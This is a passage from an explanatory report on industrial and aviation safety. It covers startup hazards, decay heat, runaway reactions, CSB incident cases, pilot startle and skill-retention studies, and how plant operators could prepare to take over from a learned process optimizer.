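When an operator runs out of time, the shutdown system can trip the plant. This is an advantage over an aircraft, and it probably explains why many plant upsets end as a loss of production. A trip can still disturb the equipment around it. The PTQ article describes a refinery steam project where losing the steam supply could have caused a cascade of shutdowns.

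The larger hazard is usually the restart. A typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends under 10% of its time in startups, shutdowns and abnormal conditions, but over half of its process safety incidents happen then, according to *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article in Chemical Processing by ExxonMobil safety engineers Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim. If 10% of the time produced half of the incidents, these conditions would have nine times as many incidents per hour as normal running.

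The CSB repeats a similar claim, that incidents are five times more common during startup than in normal operation. Both figures are old. The CSB's comes from a 1992 insurance review, and Ostrowski and Keim relied on analyses from 1998.

Newer insurance data supports the general picture. *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017) covers 100 fires and explosions from 1996 to 2015 that each cost more than $50 million. Leaks from corroded or badly joined equipment caused 43 of them, mostly during normal operation. Of the other 57, 9% happened during normal operation, 28% during maintenance and 63% in non-routine or abnormal conditions.

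| What preceded the loss, among all 100 | Number of losses |
|---|---|
| Startup | 19 |
| Switching between pieces of equipment | 9 |
| Power failure | 4 |
| Equipment trip | 2 |
| Planned shutdown | 0 |

Starting up therefore looks far more dangerous than stopping. The table does not give the risk per trip, because nobody counted the trips that ended safely. It also leaves out accidents that killed people but destroyed little equipment.

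Operators also have the most to do by hand during startups. CSB (2005) noted that many automatic systems run under manual control during a startup, and that three accidents during startups of continuous process equipment had caused 22 deaths and more than 170 injuries. An operator who trips a plant to escape an unfamiliar operating point must later restart it through conditions that may be even less familiar. Clarke (2022) points out in *The Hazards of Transient Operations* that better control systems and longer runs between maintenance shutdowns mean that some operators work for years without meeting an emergency or a startup.

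The cost of a trip can also make people reluctant to shut a unit down. Clarke recommends that companies never penalize an operator for shutting down a unit that has become too ambiguous to run comfortably. At Toledo, managers had decided against shutting down the distillation tower.

### Processes that carry on after a stop

Some equipment stays dangerous after it has stopped. A nuclear reactor's chain reaction ends within seconds of a shutdown, but the fission products keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat is about 6 or 7% of full power at first, a little over 1% after an hour and about 0.5% after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically eight seconds into the accident, but its core was damaged afterwards.

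Chemical reactions can behave similarly. A reaction that releases heat usually speeds up as it gets hotter and releases heat faster, while cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and its coolant. Above a certain temperature, the cooling cannot keep up and the reaction runs away. Dividing the remaining temperature margin by the current rate of temperature rise would then overestimate the time left, because that rate keeps increasing.

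Stopping the feed may not help, because the material already in the vessel can keep reacting. In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after operators had shut it down. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that steam had leaked through closed valves and slowly heated 1,200 gallons of a chemical left inside until it decomposed. The explosion injured three workers.

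A failed startup at BP Amoco's plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, led to an explosion in 2001. Workers had diverted an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a tank meant for such upsets. The plastic kept decomposing, and some of it solidified and blocked the vent. When workers tried to open the cover 12 hours later, it blew off and killed three of them.

Equipment for reaching a safe state can create hazards. At the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, an interlock kept the valve at the bottom of each reactor closed while the reactor was under pressure. Clarke describes how a previous owner had added a manual bypass so that operators could relieve a runaway reaction by connecting the reactor to an empty one. In 2004, an operator who was cleaning one reactor apparently went to another by mistake and used the bypass to open its valve during a reaction. The resulting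 explosion killed five people.

In 2008, a runaway reaction caused an explosion that killed two people at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia. The pesticide unit was restarting after a shutdown to upgrade its computer controls and install a new reaction vessel. Nobody had fully tested and calibrated the equipment, and operators had too little training on the new controls. The CSB's account is about conventional controls, but a plant that restarts with a new learned optimizer could have the same gaps in testing and training.

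### An aircraft can hold as well

A pilot cannot trip an aircraft, but steady cruise is close to a safe state. A pilot who loses the airspeed readings can hold the known attitude and power that the Air France procedure called for, and the aircraft will keep flying safely while the crew works out what has failed.

The pilot has to set both attitude and power. On Air France 447, the engines had stuck at a power too low for level flight, so the plane would have slowly lost speed even at the right attitude. Holding a steady attitude and power also requires enough height and fuel, and a pilot who is already in a stall has to lower the nose instead. Holding them would not have saved Asiana 214, which was too low and too slow.

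Many plants have similar intermediate states, such as circulating the oil in Toledo's tower without adding more. The best holding action depends on the operating point. Freezing every valve is safe if the plant is steady, but risky if an optimizer stopped halfway through a series of moves. During an uneventful cruise, a pilot's holding action may well be simpler and better defined than a plant operator's.

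### When slowness helps

Extra time is most useful to operators who know early that something is wrong and can hold the process steady while they investigate. They can check one reading against another, call an engineer or ask somebody who has not yet formed an opinion. ONR's rule and the NRC's assumption that people make a tenth as many errors later on both depend on this.

Three Mile Island supports only half of that reasoning. The operators throttled the emergency pumps less than five minutes after the accident began, well inside ONR's 30-minute period. ONR also expects plants to prevent operators from disabling a safety system while a protection signal still requires it, and that safeguard would have stopped them. But they then kept the wrong explanation for about two hours, so more time alone did not correct the error. The Davis-Besse operators, who had more time because their reactor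 was at low power, corrected the same mistake much sooner.

A slow process can make a wrong explanation harder to abandon, because evidence against it arrives late and gradually. The crew can explain away each new reading separately, as the Three Mile Island supervisor did with the hot pipe, and every action based on the mistake may use up more margin. In a stalled aircraft, the pilot gets a stall warning and can see the altitude falling within seconds, although people can misread these signs too, as the Air France crew did.

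Delay also makes it hard for operators to learn from their own actions. At Toledo, cutting off the light crude took about 40 minutes to affect the tower. An operator who has changed several other things in the meantime cannot easily tell which change the plant is responding to.

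## Which of aviation's remedies work, and which can a plant use?

Plant operators learn little from their own moves when a process takes 40 minutes to respond, so they have to prepare for a takeover in other ways. Of the methods airlines have tried, simulator training with unpredictable scenarios has the clearest evidence, although it comes mainly from one trial with 20 pilots. Methods for calming down after a startle have had mixed results. Accident investigators have recommended better alerts and spoken announcements of mode changes, but nobody seems to have measured how much these help.

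### Training with failures that pilots can't predict

In 2018, researchers in the Netherlands trained 20 airline pilots to handle the same failures, a failed engine or a stuck rudder, in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. When one engine loses power, the other turns and rolls the aircraft, and below about 80 knots the control surfaces cannot counteract this. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, about 30 minutes in all.

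Half the pilots knew which failure was coming and how to respond, and they practised one type at a time. The other half knew only that something would go wrong, and they practised a mix of types with varied timing and wind. This second group generally took longer to identify the failures during practice, presumably because they had to work out the cause themselves.

In the main test, the right engine faded during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Neither group had practised landing in that condition. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group added power when the aircraft began to roll, which made the roll worse.

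The researchers also gave both groups a failure unrelated to the practice, in which the airspeed reading slowly fell below the true speed. The groups took 118 and 136 seconds on average to identify it, a difference that could easily be chance. So the training seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft with uneven thrust behaves, but not a general skill of coping with surprise. The tests came straight after the practice, so the trial can't show how long the benefit lasts.

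Regulators now require upset prevention and recovery training, in which pilots practise getting out of stalls and unusual attitudes. European rules also cover startle and surprise in that training, according to *Startle Effect Management*, a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European regulator, EASA. But Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues point out in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* that instructors usually explain these exercises in advance, which removes the surprise. Pilots may still learn the recovery movements this way, but the simulator stalls described earlier showed that they can lose much of a practised recovery when a stall is unexpected.

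A plant could copy the unpredictable training if it had a good simulator and an instructor who didn't announce the failure. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 studies of how people lose and keep complex skills. Drills helped people remember a skill but not apply it to new situations. Teaching them how the parts of a system affect each other helped with both, though beginners needed some drilling first. For the invented distillation column, a drill would teach an operator to lower the temperature before cutting the reboiler flow. An operator who was also taught how the column works would know that the flow was keeping the product pure, and could apply that at a different corner.

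Control rooms could also vary how teams work together during training. Klostermann and colleagues describe a study in which trainers deliberately disrupted teams' usual ways of coordinating. After a break without practice, those teams performed better than teams that had learned written communication rules or whose members had studied each other's jobs.

### Breathing before acting

Because stress makes reframing harder, several airlines teach pilots to pause, calm down and look at the whole situation before they decide what is wrong.

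NLR and the airline KLM developed a method named "unload, roll, power" after the steps for recovering an aircraft. Pilots first sit back, breathe deeply and check on their colleague. Next they call out what they observe without interpreting it, and only then decide what to do. About 40 KLM pilots learned the method in a classroom and a simulator.

Instructors could compare 19 of the pilots before and after the whole course. The number who called out observations before interpreting them rose from 8 to 16. But calling out observations is a step in the method, so the increase shows that the pilots applied their training but not that they made better decisions. NLR found no other significant improvement in performance. The trial had no control group, and the emergency changed from an electrical failure in the first test to a lightning strike in the last.

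Right after the course, 89% of the pilots said they would probably or definitely use the method. Two months later, 18 of them answered a follow-up questionnaire. Nine had been startled or surprised in flight, and one of those nine had used the method.

*The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) reports a better-controlled test. Twelve airline pilots learned a method called COOL (calm down, observe, outline, lead), and 12 others flew the same practice scenarios without it. All 24 then faced four emergencies in a simulated light aircraft, and the researchers scored each pilot by the number of criteria met.

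| What the researchers scored | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying, such as stopping a roll or keeping up speed | 55% | 78% |
| Finding the cause | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions, such as leaving the flaps alone or allowing a longer approach | 60% | 34% |

The method improved the pilots' later decisions but worsened their response in the first seconds. In one emergency, cargo broke loose and the nose pitched up violently. Voice recordings survived for eight of the COOL pilots who let the nose rise too far. Five of them started reading out their instruments before they had recovered, although the researchers had told them that flying the aircraft came first. They may have been too eager to use a method they had just learned, but a pilot in a real emergency could make the same mistake. Landman and colleagues suggest adding "fly" as the first step.

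A newer method, "Aviate, Breathe, Check", does put flying first. In 2025, Vlaskamp and others asked 234 helicopter pilots about startle and described the method to them. Of the 192 who answered the question, 93% said they would or might use it if trained. The pilots' main objection was lack of time, and they thought the method least useful for tail rotor emergencies, in which the helicopter can start to spin and the pilot has to react at once. The survey measured opinions of a method that hardly any of them had learned, so it can't show whether the method works.

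Vlaskamp also cites an airline survey in which 71 of 85 pilots who had used a breathing method after a real event found it moderately or very useful. That count leaves out pilots who forgot to use the method, and forgetting or declining to use such methods seems to be common. In *Pilot evaluations of a non-verbal startle and surprise management method*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) taught 38 pilots to look slowly from the side window across the instruments to the other pilot, but only 18% did so in the training scenario that followed.

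In interviews with ten pilots from one airline, Vlaskamp and colleagues found what they call a "startle paradox". The more stressed pilots are, the more they need to pause, but the stronger their urge to act immediately. The pilots saw little benefit for automation surprises. One thought that in most such cases pilots know what is happening and had simply expected something else. The pilots did value the step of checking on a colleague, who might be startled without realizing it.

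A pause usually takes up a smaller share of a plant operator's available time than of a pilot's. A ten-second pause uses under 1% of the 30 minutes available in the invented drum, but more than a quarter of the 36 seconds in the small vessel. An operator would therefore first need to check whether anything must happen in the next minute. In the COOL trial, the better decisions came after the immediate danger had passed, which is also when operators do most of their work in a slow upset.

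Knowing when to pause is harder, because a slow drift provides no cue. Operators could agree in advance to read out the main measurements on certain cues, such as an optimizer switching off or two instruments disagreeing. This extension of the cockpit methods is untested.

### Which skills fade?

Asiana's pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet, according to the NTSB. After the accident at San Francisco, the NTSB (2014) recommended that the airline allow more manual flight in training and in normal service. Whether this helps depends on which skills pilots lose when they fly mostly with automation.

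*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, each with and without the automation. The pilots had nearly 18,000 flying hours on average.

The 16 pilots' steering and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact, although only two said they even sometimes practised with the autopilot and flight director off. They did much worse at the mental part of the job. Navigating without the flight management computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

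The researchers then switched off the system that reports instrument failures and gave every pilot false airspeed readings. All 16 noticed that something was wrong, but 15 set off the stall warning, and half set it off four times or more. Pilots whose regular training had included confusing instrument readings did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

The researchers also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation does. The correlations fit that idea, but pilots who were weaker to begin with may also have paid less attention. The researchers didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers,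 so they could not measure the decline in skill directly.

This pattern is worrying for plants because the basic control loops already handle the work that resembles steering. An operator who takes over from an optimizer mostly has to remember steps, keep track of the plant's state and decide which readings to believe. More time in manual control would help only if it exercised those skills.

### How fast do operators forget a procedure?

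Frank and Kluge (2018) studied skills of this kind in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* In three experiments, 240 engineering students learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant. One version had a fixed sequence of 13 steps, another added steps that depended on a temperature, and the last added a second sequence to run in parallel. A week later, most of the students had a refresher of about half an hour. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant without help. The table gives their mistakes as a share of all possible mistakes.

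| Refresher in the second week | Fixed sequence | Steps that depend on a temperature | Two sequences in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four practice runs with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One run as a test, without help | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Practice runs roughly halved mistakes in every version. The other refreshers helped less, and in the second version the refreshers as a group did not reliably work better than no refresher. In an earlier experiment with 68 people, Kluge and Frank found that practicing the skill and demonstrating it both helped people retain it, but demonstrating it took more mental effort.

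Students with no refresher forgot quickly. In the fixed-sequence version, their average output of purified gas fell from 337 litres to 83 in two weeks. An operator with years of experience would probably forget more slowly than students with two hours of training, but a crew that performs a start-up once every few years has much more time to forget.

Regulators require periodic refreshers in aviation, nuclear power and shipping, but not in every high-risk industry, according to Klostermann and colleagues. Where refreshers are voluntary, a plant has to decide how many hours to take operators off shift for them. Those in these experiments were short and used a fairly simple simulator, so refreshers need not be expensive.

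### Practising at a point the optimizer chose

The students' start-up had a written sequence that engineers knew to be correct. A pilot who switches off the autopilot on a quiet approach takes over in conditions that every pilot has flown since training. An operating point chosen by an optimizer may have no procedure and no experienced operator who can demonstrate how to hold it. Instructors may not know what good performance looks like.

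The simulator may also be wrong there. Engineers can check a simulator only against conditions in which the real plant has run, and optimizers push towards limits where small changes can have large effects. Suppose the real column floods at a reboiler flow of 3.8 (in the earlier units), but its simulator puts the limit at 4. An operator could then practise at 3.9 without flooding the simulated column, although that flow would flood the real one.

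The best operating point also moves with prices, feed and weather. If a plant has ten inputs, each with an upper and a lower limit, those limits alone form a region with 1,024 (2¹⁰) corners. Most of them will never be profitable, but operators could still meet far more than they could learn one at a time. This favours varied practice, which helped pilots in a situation they had not rehearsed.

A plant could load recent operating data into its simulator, check that the simulator reproduces what the real plant did, and then switch off the simulated optimizer without warning the operators. Operators at ENEOS Materials got some live practice by entering the AI's recommendations by hand, but they did not practise a sudden handover. Planned handovers on the real plant could add that practice if engineers first moved the plant a little further from its limits, though operators would then be practising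 near the optimizer's operating point, not at it.

### Settings to fall back on

The best-defined fallback in aviation is the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set a known nose attitude and engine power. The right combination depends on the aircraft's weight, altitude and flap setting.

Pilots often don't use the procedure, as the BEA found when it studied earlier flights. In one emergency in the COOL trial, the indicated airspeed fell one knot further below the true speed every second, and a cockpit checklist gave the known settings. Only half the pilots in each group reduced the throttle from full power within two minutes. A pilot has to suspect the airspeed reading before looking for settings to use in its place.

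A plant could list the valve positions and setpoints at which it has run steadily by hand. The list would have to be longer than a pilot's, because stable settings depend on the feed rate, the feed composition, the weather and the condition of the equipment. Engineers would also have to check the settings after maintenance, much as they check alarms.

The list should include a route as well as a destination. In the invented column, the optimizer's corner is at T = 4 and R = 4, and the middle of the region that operators run by hand is at T = 1.5 and R = 2. The purity limit is 2T − R ≤ 4.

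| How the operator moves back | Highest value of 2T − R on the way | Product stays pure enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first, then reboiler flow | 4 | Yes |
| Both together, in proportion | 4 | Yes |
| Reboiler flow first, then temperature | 6 | No |

Returning to the middle would reduce the extra profit from $160 an hour to $65, so an eight-hour shift there would cost $760. That is probably cheap compared with a trip. Operators could occasionally run the plant at the recorded settings during normal operation to confirm that they still work and to get some practice. But the settings would not help if the plant had already left the region where they are stable.

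### Alerts that depend on context

When Asiana 214 reached 500 feet, an alert that checked only speed would not have sounded. The NTSB asked the FAA to have specialists draw up requirements for context-dependent low-energy alerts. Such an alert could combine height, thrust and loss of speed to warn the crew while they could still climb away. The engineering reasoning is sound, but the recommendation did not come with a trial showing how many accidents the alerts would prevent or how many false alarms they would cause.

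A plant could build a similar alert that divides the remaining margin by the rate of change to estimate the time left. At Toledo, the naphtha drum filled at 8.4 percentage points a minute, starting from 47%. An ordinary alarm set at 80%, for example, would have left the operators 2.4 minutes before the drum was full. An alarm that sounded whenever the drum was less than ten minutes from full could have given them about six minutes.

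Noise makes this difficult. If sloshing liquid makes a level reading jump by half a point in six seconds, the software calculates a rise of five points a minute. Averaging the readings over a longer period removes the false rise but delays the warning. A refinery with as many alarms as Toledo would also have to remove some before adding new ones.

The person who takes over needs a different kind of alert. When an optimizer stops, one message could list the variables closest to their limits and the moves the optimizer had planned but not made. A reading that is normal under the optimizer but risky under manual control should trigger a warning only after the handover.

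### Saying the mode aloud

After Asiana 214, the NTSB told the airline to reinforce its rule that pilots call out the changes they make to the automation, which gives the other pilot a chance to notice a mistake. The crew had not followed that rule. The change to HOLD was also a side effect of moving the thrust levers, so a pilot who announced only the modes he had selected would not have mentioned it.

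The NTSB's other advice on modes depended less on the pilots noticing anything. The board asked Asiana to have its 777 crews turn off both flight directors after disconnecting the autopilot on a visual approach, unless they were following their guidance. On the accident flight, this would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode whatever the pilot believed about it. The advice works only on aircraft whose automation has that logic, and it adds a step that a busy crew can forget.

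Plant operators could call out mode changes too, but a server failure might change the modes of dozens of loops at once, too many to read out usefully. Software would have to list together the loops whose actual mode differs from the one the operator requested. An operator working alone would also have no colleague to hear a callout, and so would have to rely more on the display.

### Learning across a fleet

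Airlines fly many aircraft of the same type, so a rare fault shows up somewhere in the fleet long before most individual crews meet it. The expected number of events is

events = number of similar units × events per unit per year × years

A fault that occurs once in 500 years of operation would appear about twice a year in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, once every 25 years across 20 similar plants, and probably never at a single plant. Pilots also report problems to shared systems such as NASA's, so researchers can search tens of thousands of accounts.

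Sharing reports does not fix a problem by itself, as the earlier cases of blocked speed probes and the Davis-Besse incident showed. Someone has to study what the operators did as well as how the event ended.

A learned optimizer makes it harder to compare unexpected moves across plants. Two plants could buy the same product and end up with different control policies, because each controller trained on data from its own site. An unexpected move at one plant might therefore be of little use in predicting what the other's controller will do. A useful report of such a move would have to include the operating point, the limits in force, what the operators expected and how long they had to respond.

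Even if no two plants are laid out alike, many use the same makes of compressor, instrument and control software. A report of the fired heater that nearly burned, for example, would be useful at any plant where engineers had replaced an old temperature instrument with a new one.
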